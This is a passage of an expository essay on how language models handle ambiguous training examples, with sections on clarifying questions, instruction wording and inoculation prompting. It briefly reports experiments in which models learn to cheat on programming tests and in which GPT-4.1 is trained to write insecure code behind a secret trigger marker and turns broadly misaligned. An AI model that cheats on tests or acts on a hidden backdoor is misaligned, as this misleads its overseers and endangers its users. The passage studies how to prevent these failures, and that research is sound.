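When the instructions didn't name the feature that mattered, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing. But people were always right on sentences with and without "not", evidently because they assumed that the negation mattered, though the examples didn't show that it did. When the instructions named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and the best model came close.

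The researchers also showed people and models up to 20 examples without naming the feature, and the best model then did better than people. Both did worse than an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples rule out one feature and makes no mistakes after that. Fine-tuning ordinary language models on ambiguous examples greatly improved their performance on new ambiguous tasks, so it seems that models can learn to handle ambiguity. But no person or model in these tests could ask which feature mattered. A model may be uncertain when it guesses X or Y, but the guess alone doesn't show that.

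With the agreeable examples, a system that was considering all three rules could ask what to say about the bad business plan. If the developer replied "warn her", only "help the user" would remain. If he replied "agree", the system would also need to ask about the mistaken sum. In general, *k* yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules. The answers are just more labelled examples, but the system chooses the most informative cases.

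Asking can also help when the developer has never considered whether a helpful model should discourage a bad business plan. His answer would then be a decision, like the one carvers may have made about the Burmese stone, but he would at least know he was making it.

The system could instead ask him, "Should I be helpful or agreeable?" He would presumably say "helpful", but his answer would settle the matter only if the system understood the word as he did.

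### Words the system must already understand

The same condition applies to every description. Tan and colleagues tested it by teaching a small model that "You are Alice" meant answering in capitals and "You are Bob" meant answering in Spanish. They then used these phrases in place of ordinary instructions when training the model on capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish, though it had not worked before the model learned the association. "You are Alice" was less effective, even though the model had learned its meaning in the same way.

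The developer avoids the regress that troubled the hybrid theory, because pretraining has already given the model some grasp of "Spanish", "correct" and "helpful". But he can't assume that this grasp is right. The model acquired it from examples too, and those may have left "helpful" ambiguous in the same way as his own. If the people whose writing the model learned from usually called agreeable answers helpful, adding the word "helpful" to the prompt would not separate the two rules.

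A model's failure to follow an instruction doesn't prove that it misunderstood, though. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, none of the inoculating instructions made a base model cheat on programming tests before training, but they still reduced how much it learned to cheat from examples of cheating.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Inoculation requires the developer to know what he wants to prevent, but he may not need to know it in detail. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code only when a secret marker appeared in the prompt, and the model became broadly misaligned whenever it saw the marker. A training instruction that mentioned "an unusual token", without identifying it, largely prevented this. The researchers did have to know that a marker existed, because instructions that mentioned only malice or unusual behaviour were much less effective.

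Lee and colleagues' method can find a rule that no person has thought of, but only if the unlabelled data contain cases where that rule gives a different answer. If every cow in both sets of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the method cannot distinguish a rule based on the animal from one based on the background.

The three rules for helpful answers were also only the ones that came to mind. The developer might add examples of a corrected sum and a warning about a bad business plan, and the examples would still fit the rule "point out mistakes, otherwise agree". That rule fails a user who is right but wants to practise defending her view before a debate, because she needs the model to argue with her. None of the developer's examples, descriptions or contrast cases would have covered that.
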